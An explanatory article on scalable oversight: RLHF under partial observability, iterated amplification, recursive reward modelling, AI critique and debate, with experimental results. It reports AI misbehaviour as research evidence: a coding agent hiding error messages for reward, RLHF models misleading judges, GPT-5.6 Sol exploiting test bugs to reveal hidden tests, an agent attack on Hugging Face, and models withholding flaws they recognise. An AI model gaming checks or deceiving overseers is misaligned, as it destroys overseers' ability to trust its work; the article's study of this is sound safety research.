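# Recursive oversight and eliciting latent knowledge: training AI on work its overseers cannot fully check

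## Why a training signal is only as good as what the overseer knows

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research on how to train AI systems on work that their trainers cannot fully check. Developers shape modern AI systems largely by rewarding outputs that a judge considers good. This works as long as the judge can tell good work from work that only looks good. When the judge cannot, training rewards both equally, and a more capable system has more ways to produce bad work that convinces the judge.

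Two families of proposals address the problem. Recursive oversight uses AI systems to help judge AI outputs and repeats the step as the systems grow stronger. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) tries to make a model report what it already knows about its own work, so that overseers can base their judgement on the facts.

### Training from judgements

The best-known way of training on judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In outline it has four steps:

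1. A model produces outputs, for instance two answers to the same question.
2. A person compares the answers and picks the better one.
3. From many such choices, developers fit a second model, the reward model, which assigns a score to any output.
4. They adjust the first model so that its outputs score higher.

The person in step 2 is the overseer, whose judgement decides the reward. An overseer can also be an AI system, or a person and an AI system together. Outer alignment is the problem of making that reward favour what the developers want. Inner alignment is the separate question of whether a model trained on a good reward goes on behaving accordingly in situations that training did not cover. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* describes a default view in the field that inner alignment matters more and that scalable oversight is the only useful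 outer alignment research left to do.

The weak point is step 2. The speaker in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, observed that AI systems take on harder tasks as they progress, but people's ability to reliably evaluate hard tasks does not improve with them. He expected RLHF to start failing once AI work becomes too hard for people to evaluate reliably.

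### The hidden error message

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a fault in a program, and the overseer sees only the log. The overseer gives one point for a clean log and nothing for an error. If the agent attempts a real repair, it succeeds 70% of the time, and the log shows an error when it fails. If the agent suppresses the error message instead, the fault remains but the log is clean 95% of the time. Attempting a repair therefore earns 0.70 points on average and suppressing the message earns 0.95, although only a repair can produce a working program. Training reinforces the behaviour that scores higher, so it pushes the agent towards suppressing the message, even if the agent has no malice.

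Stricter marking does not help. If the overseer gives a clean log only half a point, the average falls to 0.35 for attempting a real repair and 0.475 for hiding the fault. Hiding stays ahead as long as a clean log earns more than an error, because a real repair and a hidden fault leave the same evidence. More information does change the ranking. If the overseer reruns the program in a fraction *a* of cases and gives no points where the fault persists, hiding earns an average of 0.95 × (1 − *a*). This is less than the original 0.70 for attempting a real repair once the overseer checks more than about 26% of cases.

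In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) gave the problem a general form. They start from the usual mathematical model of RLHF, in which an overseer compares two sequences of events, *s* and *s′*, and prefers *s* with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(*s*) − G(*s′*)))).

G is the true total value of a sequence, and β measures how consistently the overseer picks the better of two sequences. With β = 1 and a difference in value of 2, the overseer picks correctly 88% of the time. An overseer who sees everything still makes occasional mistakes, but with enough comparisons, their choices determine G up to a constant, so the behaviour that scores best under the learned reward is also truly the best.

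Under partial observability the overseer sees only some signs of what happened and has to form a belief about the rest. The comparisons then reflect a different quantity, which Lang and colleagues write G_obs: the value that the overseer expects, given those signs. Ordinary RLHF has no way of telling G_obs from G and trains the agent to maximise G_obs. Where G_obs exceeds G, the overseer overestimates the agent's work, and where it falls short, the overseer underestimates it. Two failures follow, each defined by comparison with the policy (the rule by which an agent chooses its actions) that is truly best:

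- **Deceptive inflation:** the trained policy raises the average overestimate and looks better to the overseer.
- **Overjustification:** the trained policy lowers the average underestimate, but at a cost in true value.

Hiding the error message is deceptive inflation. An overseer who takes clean logs at face value overestimates this behavior by 0.95 on average, but does not overestimate honest repair. Overjustification is easier to overlook because it leaves the overseer better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser proving that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

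Their theorem holds that when RLHF under partial observability ranks a policy that is not truly best above one that is, the higher-ranked policy must show at least one of the two failures. The gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. The higher-ranked policy looks better than the truly best one but is worse, so its gap is larger, which means that its overestimate is larger or its underestimate is smaller. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, and it does not establish how often the ranking by appearance differs from the ranking by true quality in practice.

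If developers knew what the overseer believes on seeing each sign, they could try to correct for the overseer's blind spots by building that belief into the learning step. Lang and colleagues tried this on four small simulated cases in which ordinary RLHF had failed. The correction recovered the best policy in three of them, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. When two outcomes always look the same to the overseer, however, developers can learn only an average of their values from the overseer's choices, not the difference between them, no matter how many comparisons they collect. Real overseers are also harder to model than the simulated ones, whose beliefs the experimenters set.

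### Seeing everything and still not knowing

Rerunning the program works because it settles the question. Much of the work developers would like to give AI systems has no such test, and for that work, seeing all the evidence may not be enough. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called this the problem of informed oversight. To reward an agent properly, the overseer has to know whatever the agent knows about how good a proposed action is.

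When an AI system guards a computer network, its overseer can watch every bit that crosses the network and learn almost nothing, because a sequence that looks innocuous may let an attacker in. If the overseer gives a high reward whenever no attack is apparent, the system gets the same reward for disabling the alarms as for stopping attacks. The system can know more than the overseer because of how it was trained. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to improve its score, can build in regularities from the training data that nobody has written down. An overseer with the same data may not learn the same things from it.

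Making the overseer smarter than the agent does not remove the difficulty. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, considers an overseer B that is smarter than the agent A it supervises. A produces an output *y* and receives a reward B(*y*), which is B's estimate of the output's true value U(*y*). If A cannot foresee any error in that estimate, the output it expects to earn the highest reward is also the one it expects to have the highest true value. But A may have had thoughts while choosing *y* that B did not have. Suppose A solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and hands over part of its answer. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of B's solutions will not match A's fragment, so B cannot tell whether the fragment belongs to any solution. In another example, B wants cat pictures without hidden messages but cannot detect such messages,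 so it must give every cat picture the same score.

These examples call for different remedies. A comment under the Arbital entry points out that the Sudoku agent can justify its answer by showing the full solution, and an overseer can easily reward it for this. There is no short proof that a picture is clean, only that it isn't, and an agent whose picture isn't clean has no reason to supply that proof. Realistic work has arguments on both sides, so an overseer needs a way to draw out the ones that count against the agent.

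Giving low marks to anything the overseer does not understand is safe in a sense, but it rules out some actions that work well for reasons that are very hard to discover. An agent that may never use them will do worse than a rival trained without the restriction. Strengthening the overseer later may not close the gap, since by then the agent will be capable of more intricate actions. If the overseer makes an exception for actions that have worked before, the original problem returns, because hiding an error message also produces an apparent record of success.

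It seems right to hold an AI agent to a higher standard than people who make their own decisions, even though they also fail to foresee bad consequences. Someone who devises a sophisticated plan usually understands why it works. Training, by contrast, tries many behaviours and keeps those that score well, including some that succeed only because of what the overseer missed. The danger therefore depends on how strongly training selects for high scores, which differs a good deal between methods.

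### Evidence from people and current models

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training produces this effect without anyone intending it. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers on reading comprehension and programming tasks, then compared the verdicts with answers known to be correct. RLHF made the model better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading comprehension and 18.3% on programming. The models are old and the judges were short of time, so the percentages will not carry over to other settings, but the direction of the change is what the theory predicts for overseers who cannot look closely.

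More time and a complete record do not always help. *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* describes the investigation of a 2026 incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, did most of the transcript analysis. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts from agents that had run for several days, and could make sense of them only by relying heavily on other AI systems. Those systems were about as capable as the agents under investigation, yet their reports often left out key details or were wrong and overconfident. The investigators were not assigning rewards, but an overseer who had to assign one from the same material would have had little basis for it.

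The problem also affects the measurement of new models. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the suite contains over 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. It measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

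METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted concealed source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate of the model's ability depends almost entirely on what the scorer does with such attempts:

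| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Although METR was measuring the model rather than training it, training requires the same decision about what counts as success, and a scorer that missed the exploits would have given them full reward.

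METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so overt, since a developer able to catch this would probably catch worse. It also warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because training might have taught it to evade detection. OpenAI had the right to approve the text before publication, but METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result. The warning applies to overseers generally, because the harder a model is trained against the faults its overseer can see, the less evidence a clean record gives that it behaves well.

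### Scalable and recursive oversight

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" in conflicting ways. Broadly, it covers any method meant to keep judgement reliable as the systems being judged become more capable, and some researchers include better training or software for human overseers. Some object to the name because it suggests methods that would work on arbitrarily powerful systems.

"Recursive oversight" is a narrower term for oversight in which AI systems help judge AI outputs and each improved overseer helps produce the next. Some who prefer this term restrict it further, to techniques that build strong oversight from weak oversight. That restricted definition includes amplification, which splits a hard question into easier ones for AI assistants to answer. It excludes debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposed answers before a weaker judge, although debate fits the wider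 definition. The distinction has some use because a person can doubt that strong oversight will ever be built from weak oversight and still think that some future form of debate might work at any level of capability.

Researchers hold four main positions on how to make up for what the overseer doesn't know. Supporters of amplification expect that a person with AI assistants can oversee systems that no person could oversee alone, and that those systems, once trained, will be better assistants for the next round. Supporters of AI critics and debate would train AI systems to point out flaws in one another's work, so that the overseer has the easier job of judging the criticism. Researchers working on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) would extract from the model what the overseer cannot see, such as that someone has tampered with a camera, the example *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses to state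 the problem. Others doubt that recursive methods can keep up with arbitrarily powerful systems and would use them on AI of roughly human ability or somewhat above it, where they expect better oversight to be valuable.

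## The case for building stronger overseers from weaker ones

Supporters of recursive oversight start from the observations that judging work is often easier than producing it, and that people can often split a judgement that is too hard for them into several they can manage.

Some mathematical problems are much easier to check than to solve. With known methods, finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponentially long, but a proposed route is quick to check. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assume that many of the tasks people care about are also easier to evaluate than to do. They grant that the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard to check as to work out, but argue that the overseer can also ask for an explanation, which is typically easier to check than to find.

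In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) extended the argument to assistants that help judge a system's work. Such an assistant has an easier job than the system, so its help should be easier to judge as well.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this idea into a training algorithm for answering questions. It involves a person, H, and a model, X, which begins by answering at random. H and several copies of X together form the amplified system. Four processes run side by side:

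1. H receives a question and asks X a subquestion that would help to answer it. After a fixed number of subquestions, H answers the original question.
2. A second model learns to imitate H's part, which consists of choosing subquestions and combining the answers.
3. The imitator takes H's place and, together with X, answers many more questions.
4. X learns to give those answers directly, without asking subquestions.

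Step 4 is distillation, training one model to quickly give the answers that a slower process would produce. At first X can't help H, so the amplified system can answer only what H can answer alone. Once X has learned those answers, H can split slightly harder questions into parts that X can handle, and X then learns the harder answers too. X can keep learning from the amplified system because that system can always answer slightly harder questions than X can alone.

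The person matters because the task has no outside measure of success. Someone comparing two designs for a public transit system might ask X about cost, usefulness and risk. Combining the answers requires value judgements, such as how much risk is acceptable, and X is supposed to learn these along with the facts.

Christiano and colleagues tested the algorithm on five artificial tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the person. In one task, a fixed rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the system must find where an item ends up after up to 63 moves. The program can look up single moves, so it can work out two or three without help. For 40 moves, it uses X to find where the item ends up after 20, then uses X again to find where 20 more moves lead from there. Once X can reliably handle up to 3 moves, the amplified system can handle 7, and further rounds raise this to 15,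 31 and 63.

X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, using about twice as much computation per question. The program had to demonstrate its splits only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. This shows that the training loop can be stable without an external score. As Christiano and colleagues point out, it gives no evidence that people can split real tasks, because the experiments used tasks with a known way of splitting them.

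### The tree of humans

If X learned perfectly at every round, its answers would approach those of a person who can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano calls this idealised tree HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". If each person asks five subquestions and the tree continues for ten levels below the top, it contains more than 12 million people. Training doesn't require running the whole tree, because each round splits questions only one level deep and uses X in place of all the levels below.

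HCH lets researchers consider whether the tree would give good and safe answers separately from whether training would produce a model that matches it. Supporters have hoped that the tree could reach whatever conclusions one person would reach by thinking for a very long time. Critics see no reason to expect many short efforts to achieve the same result.

### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues proposed a related method, recursive reward modelling, in the same year. Developers first train an agent, A₁, on a task whose results a person can judge without help. A₁ then helps the person judge the work of a second agent, A₂, during A₂'s training. A₂ in turn helps the person judge A₃'s work, and so on.

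Suppose developers want an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take a person far too long. AI assistants can summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the prose. These jobs are simpler than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them, so developers can train the assistants from human feedback in the usual way. The person then scores the novel using the assistants' reports.

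In the version of iterated amplification that Christiano and colleagues tested, the expert H splits the task itself, and the model X learns to copy the answer that H and the assistants put together. In recursive reward modelling, the person splits only the evaluation. The agent may do the task in any way that scores well, so it can find solutions that none of its judges would have thought of. Leike and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended but that turned the game in its favour.

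This freedom also brings back the problem of the hidden error message. If the evaluation leaves out one aspect of the novel, training can push that aspect in any direction. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose a list of things to check and another could look for omissions. They class their method as a form of iterated amplification, and Christiano and colleagues also expected many important applications to train X on a learned reward. The two proposals therefore differ more in their first versions than in their aims.

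### How errors add up

Both methods need tasks to split into parts that a person or an existing assistant can handle. They also need each assistant to answer honestly, because it will help judge its successor, and they need distillation to preserve nearly all of what the amplified system could do. Leike and colleagues compare the hope to a proof by induction. If the first agent is aligned, and every aligned agent is enough to train an aligned successor, then all later agents are aligned too. They leave open whether small mistakes grow from one agent to the next.

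Suppose an answer depends on 100 sub-answers, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. All of them are right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If three copies of the assistant answer each subquestion and their errors are independent, the majority answer is wrong only when at least two copies are wrong, which happens about 0.03% of the time. This raises the chance that all 100 are right to about 97%, but takes three times as much compute.

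This gain depends on the copies making different mistakes. The table keeps each copy's error rate at 1% and varies how many of its errors all three copies share:

| Share of each copy's errors common to all three | Chance that all 100 majority answers are right |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| One tenth | 88% |
| Half | 60% |
| All | 37% |

Voting can lower accuracy on questions that the copies usually get wrong. If each copy errs 60% of the time, the majority errs about 65% of the time.

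Real models share errors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini on questions relevant to AI oversight. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.60, where 0 would mean no relation. Between people and a model it was 0.41. Copies of a single model, which amplification uses, probably share more errors than models from different companies, so the independent case in the table is optimistic.

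The 37% figure is also pessimistic because it assumes that every sub-answer is necessary and that nobody notices a mistake. A person combining the answers can notice when two of them conflict. In the toy experiments, the program returned a question mark when the sub-answers were inconsistent or inconclusive. Christiano and colleagues still saw errors enter at both steps. The amplified system was slightly less accurate than X had been on the easier questions one level down, because it needed several of X's answers to be right. X was always less accurate than the amplified system it was learning to imitate.

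Dishonesty is harder to average away than random error, because every copy of an assistant may give the same false answer where it matters most. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of amplification in which the amplified overseer also inspects the model itself at intervals during training. This helps only if the overseer can recognise dishonesty. Even if every assistant is honest, a false argument may have so many plausible steps that nobody can find the error with reasonable effort. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which posed the ELK problem, claims that even perfect amplification would not solve it.

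### Early tests with people

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried the idea on a task that is slow for people to judge. The books averaged over 100,000 words, but the model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, could take in only a few pages at a time. A simple program cut each book into chunks, and the model summarised every chunk, then summarised the summaries until one remained. To train the model, people compared pairs of summaries while looking only at the text it had received for that step. Judging summaries of whole books directly would have cost over 50 times as much per comparison.

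In the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but its average score was well below that of the human summaries. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than the summaries at any single step, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors accumulating from level to level. Training at every level of the tree did no better than training only on the opening chunks and the summary that combined them. The project showed that people can usefully train a model on books they have not read. It left out distillation, since no model learned to summarize a whole book in one step.

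The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people who each see one fragment of an argument can jointly judge the whole. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge then rated a single step without seeing the rest, and the claim counted as true only if every step passed.

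Ought collected 2,722 judgements on 49 claims, 24 of them true. Judges who saw a claim without any argument did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the procedure accepted 11 claims, of which 10 were true, but it missed the other 14 true ones. Ought chose the cut-offs behind these figures after seeing the data, and other cut-offs reduced the share of accepted claims that were true from 91% to 60%. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and the data were inconclusive on whether two levels of argument worked better than one.

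Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a first version of "sandwiching", a test design that Ajeya Cotra proposed. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than ordinary participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the researchers then check the results against the experts' judgment or an existing answer key.

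Bowman and colleagues gave participants a chatbot and two sets of multiple-choice questions. One came from MMLU, a collection of mostly exam questions at school, university and professional level. The other came from QuALITY and covered stories of about 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to consult.

| Who answers | Correct on MMLU | Correct on QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
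| Model alone, with the best prompting tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants who worked with the model did better than either the participants or the model could alone. Some found ways on their own to split the question into parts. They asked the chatbot for definitions and single facts before the main question, or tested each answer option as a separate true-or-false question in a new conversation.

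The study had only five people on each task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each group because that person beat the model without help, which made it harder to observe cases where the model didn't help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which overseers of superhuman work could not. The group's combined vote on MMLU questions was wrong 19% of the time even when it reached the highest possible confidence. The experiment involved a single round of help and did not train a better assistant, so it tested only the first step of recursive oversight. Leike notes that sandwiching will stop working once developers can no longer find people who know more than the model.

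### Work in 2025 and 2026

Seven years after the original proposals, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) listed iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling among the techniques that researchers had yet to evaluate on realistic tasks. The book project is nearly an exception. Wu and colleagues presented it as an instance of both techniques, but it split the task in a fixed way and did not use distillation.

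Shi and colleagues tested a related form of splitting with much newer models. Their method, iterative subtask delegation, reverses the roles in amplification: the model divides the task, answers the parts it is confident about and leaves the rest to a person. Across 3,957 questions, groups of three raters were right 62.5% of the time without help and 64.5% with it. Help raised their accuracy by 11.5 percentage points on questions that the model got right when answering alone, but lowered it from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions that the model got wrong, so they corrected fewer of its errors.

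One likely reason is that the model left people little to do. On a set of questions about different cultures, it answered 96% of the subtasks, and raters mostly reviewed its answers. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not establish cause and effect. The result also covers only one way of dividing the work, and people who chose the subquestions themselves might stay more alert. Still, the result shows why average accuracy is a poor measure of an assisted overseer, whose value lies in catching the model's mistakes.

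*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes dividing the supervision by field of expertise instead of splitting the task. It uses complementary labels, which rule out a wrong answer without giving the right one. A specialist who cannot name the correct diagnosis may still be able to rule out a wrong one, and a model can learn from many such labels.

None of these methods is established in industry. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production, though developers may not publish everything they do.

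### Tasks that resist splitting

In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. Wu and colleagues' model, which saw only this passage, summarised the request as a proposal of marriage, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that it was an invitation to dance. A little more context would have prevented the mistake. Wu and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which small details throughout a book imply growing love or resentment. Each detail is too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the theme is lost before anyone combines the summaries.

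Ought met the same difficulty in one-page film reviews. A reviewer may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film innovative and never call it innovative, so no short quotation conveys that judgment. Critics of amplification think much expert understanding is like this. A scientist may have to hold an entire hypothesis in mind to see what is wrong with it, and a thousand people who each see a fragment may never find the flaw. If the critics are right, adding more people or more levels would not help.

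Christiano and colleagues reply that splitting a task among copies of X need not be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, X can still learn from them and start the next round more capable. The copies can work one after another, so the task does not have to divide into parallel parts. Human organisations achieve many things that no member could achieve alone, despite conflicts of interest that copies trained only to answer the question should not have. X may also learn to treat a problem as a whole, because distillation keeps the answers and discards the steps that led to them.

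The last point helps less than it may seem to, because even if X reaches an answer by a different route, it still trains on answers produced by splitting the question. If that process misses the resentment in the novel, training won't teach X to report it. The reply therefore works only if splitting improves answers at least somewhat at every level, including on questions where the evidence is spread thinly. Those are the cases where the experiments with books and film reviews had their failures.

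Supporters can answer that these experiments used shallow trees, fixed or clumsy ways of splitting tasks, and people with little time. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model that learns how to split tasks might avoid some of the failures, and Ought expected larger trees to do better. These are reasonable guesses, but they make the position hard to refute, since any failure might be due to a tree that was too small, and hard to confirm with human participants, who cannot fill a tree with millions of nodes.

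Many newer models can take in a whole novel at once, so an assistant could look for the scattered hints and report the theme to the overseer. The overseer, who has not read the book, would then have to decide whether to believe the report.

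## The case for AI critics and debate

An overseer who has not read the novel could ask a second AI system to look for mistakes in the first one's report. Supporters of AI critics argue that a model as capable as the one being judged can find flaws the overseer would miss. The critic competes with the first system and earns its reward by exposing that system's mistakes, so it has an incentive to report what it finds. Debate also lets the criticised system answer.

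### Critique

A person who can't find a bug in a large program can often confirm it once someone points to the line. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this kind of help on short texts. They trained language models on human examples to write and criticise summaries of what a text says about a given topic. One summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique said the summary should mention that the setting was a video game.

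The researchers asked people to list the flaws in a summary, either alone or with eight critiques from the model. People with critiques found about 50% more flaws. To check that these flaws were real, the researchers had some writers deliberately hide a flaw in their summary. Readers found it 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques. The writers judged 71% of the criticisms readers made with the model's help to be valid, compared with 73% of those made without it, so the help did not simply add false alarms.

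Readers working alone found flaws in 54% of the model's own summaries and rated them 5.6 out of 7 on average. With help, they found flaws in 78%, and the average rating fell to 4.9. Training on the unassisted ratings would therefore have rewarded many summaries with flaws the readers had missed.

In these tests the critic was the same model that had written the summaries. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own work improved faster. A critic might therefore keep pace with the system it judges, although Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental. The task was also easy, since people could do it themselves in about ten minutes. In the commentary *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a former colleague of the team considered the project probably the best published example of its kind,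 but not yet a convincing demonstration that the approach would work for alignment.

### Flaws that a model recognises but does not state

A critic helps only with the flaws it puts into words. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared what their models could recognise as wrong with what they could say was wrong. A model wrote two answers to the same question, and the researchers chose between them in two ways:

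- **By recognition:** they took the answer that the model itself rated less likely to contain a flaw.
- **By critique:** the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged how serious each valid criticism was, and the researchers took the answer with the less serious one.

If recognition picks better answers than critique, the model has information about their quality that its critiques do not convey. Recognition did better on the summaries and on a type of logic puzzle, while critique did better on addition and on multiple-choice reading questions. On every task except the summaries, a program that knew the correct answers checked the critiques in place of a person. Saunders and colleagues suspect that critique did better on addition and reading because of this program, which did not check the model's own ratings. On summaries, recognition's advantage was about the same for small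 and large models. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) concludes that the models know about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate".

This is a small-scale form of the ELK problem. The model uses information about an answer's quality that the overseer needs, but asking for a critique does not reveal it. The researchers could measure the gap because people could read the texts and judge the summaries themselves, whereas in the full problem nobody can supply those judgements.

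Part of the gap may arise because the model recognised the writing style of people who tended to produce poor summaries, and rated their work lower without detecting a specific flaw. Some judgements are also hard for anyone to explain. Most people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance, but would struggle to say why a particular photograph shows a cat rather than a dog.

Later models point out some flaws that weaker ones miss. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) compares people's comments on photographs with those of AI models. In one example, small models praised a blurred picture for its selective focus. Across the examples, frontier models such as GPT-5.5 named the defect and suggested much the same fix as people did.

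Even if these models state more flaws, they may also recognise more, so the gap between the two has not necessarily narrowed. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025), models identified false premises in questions far more often when told to look for errors than when given no such instruction. One reasoning model, o4-mini, pointed out the problem unprompted only 4% of the time. Models therefore sometimes fail to mention flaws they could identify, which better prompts or training might correct.

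Training can also widen the gap. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compares the reasons reward models give for choosing between two answers with the reasons people give. Training on the choice alone made the models' reasons agree less with people's. Rewarding good reasons as well raised the agreement from 25% to 37%. *Judging the Justification* (2026) likewise proposes training on pairs of explanations that reach the same correct verdict but differ in quality. Tests that score a critique by its verdict can't detect the problem because, as *RealCritic* (2025) points out, a poor critique may still reach the right verdict.

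None of these studies repeats the 2022 comparison on newer models, so they don't show whether the gap has closed. A model also may not be the best critic of its own work. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) found that, on questions about audio recordings, even some of the strongest critics were worse at finding errors in their own reasoning than in other models'.

### The debate game

A critic rewarded for persuasive objections may learn to object to good work. Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good answer can look just like a sound critique of a bad one. The overseer could ask for a critique of the critique, but the second critique might mislead too.

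Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this exchange into a game for two AI systems, here called Alice and Bob:

1. Both receive a question.
2. Each gives an answer. They may give the same one, so the rules force nobody to defend a falsehood.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who said the most true and useful things.
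5. The winner's gain equals the loser's loss, which makes the game zero-sum.

Developers train the two debaters, often copies of one model, by having them play many such games. After training, the developers need only the answer from step 2.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no further objection, Bob wins. She can't switch to Hawaii, because that would concede that Alaska was not the best answer.

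The zero-sum reward matters because the judge has no independent test of honesty. If both debaters received a bonus whenever they seemed honest, they could agree on a consistent but false story. When only one can win, each gains by exposing the other's lies. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary with the judge and subject.

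### Why the judge reads only one path

The possible statements and replies in a debate form a tree. If a debater can choose among ten statements at each turn and the debate lasts six turns, the tree has one million endpoints. The judge reads only the six statements on a single path.

That path can stand for the whole tree because the debaters choose it. If Alice's answer is right, she has a good reply to every objection, and Bob will try the objection he thinks most likely to succeed. If her answer is wrong, Bob can steer towards a point that she can't defend. Bob has ten options at each of his three turns, so checking a complete plan of Alice's replies without him would mean examining 1,000 endpoints. His choice of objections replaces that search. The judge's evidence therefore depends on the debaters' skill, since a flaw that Bob overlooks never appears on the path.

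Debate can also be shorter than amplification. To choose among 1,000 holiday destinations by comparing them in pairs, amplification needs about ten levels of subquestions. In a debate, Alice names the destination she claims is best and Bob names a better one if he can, so a judge who can compare any two destinations needs to hear only two statements.

### What debate can decide in theory

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to compare a debate with a single adviser. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Two classes of yes-or-no problems matter here:

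- **NP** contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a polynomial-time program can check. Whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once is such a problem, because the route itself is the proof.
- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

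PSPACE contains NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger, though nobody has proved this. A single adviser can convince the judge of the "yes" answers to NP problems by handing over one proof. If the network has no round trip, the adviser may have no short proof of that. In a debate, Alice can claim that no round trip exists and challenge Bob to produce one, and she wins if he can't.

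Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal debaters always reach the right answer. For example, suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 82,026 primes below 1,048,576, when there are actually 82,025. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total, so at least one is wrong. The other debater, Bob, points to a wrong one, and Alice has to divide that half again. After 20 rounds they reach a single number about which Alice is wrong. The judge only has to check that the counts add up and whether that last number is prime.

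The proof for PSPACE follows the same pattern. A program with *m* bits of memory has at most 2*ᵐ* different memory states, so it must finish within that many steps or repeat itself forever. Alice claims a final result and states what the memory holds halfway through. Bob chooses the half he disputes, and they continue until one step remains, which takes about *m* rounds. The judge then checks that step. In symbols, the answer is "yes" exactly when

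∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1.

Here q is the question, H is the judge's rule and each x is a statement. The formula means that Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge decides in her favor. If Alice makes one statement and Bob doesn't reply, the questions debate can answer are those in NP. Letting the number of turns grow polynomially with the length of the question extends this to PSPACE. Debate cannot go beyond PSPACE, because a program can work out who wins by exploring the tree of possible statements one path at a time, which requires little memory.

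The theorem makes strong assumptions:

- The judge applies a polynomial-time rule without mistakes, and that rule fits the problem. The theorem shows that a suitable judge exists for each problem, not that any particular person is one.
- Both debaters have unlimited computing power and find a winning statement whenever one exists.
- Both know exactly how the judge will decide.
- Each cares only about winning, so they do not collude.

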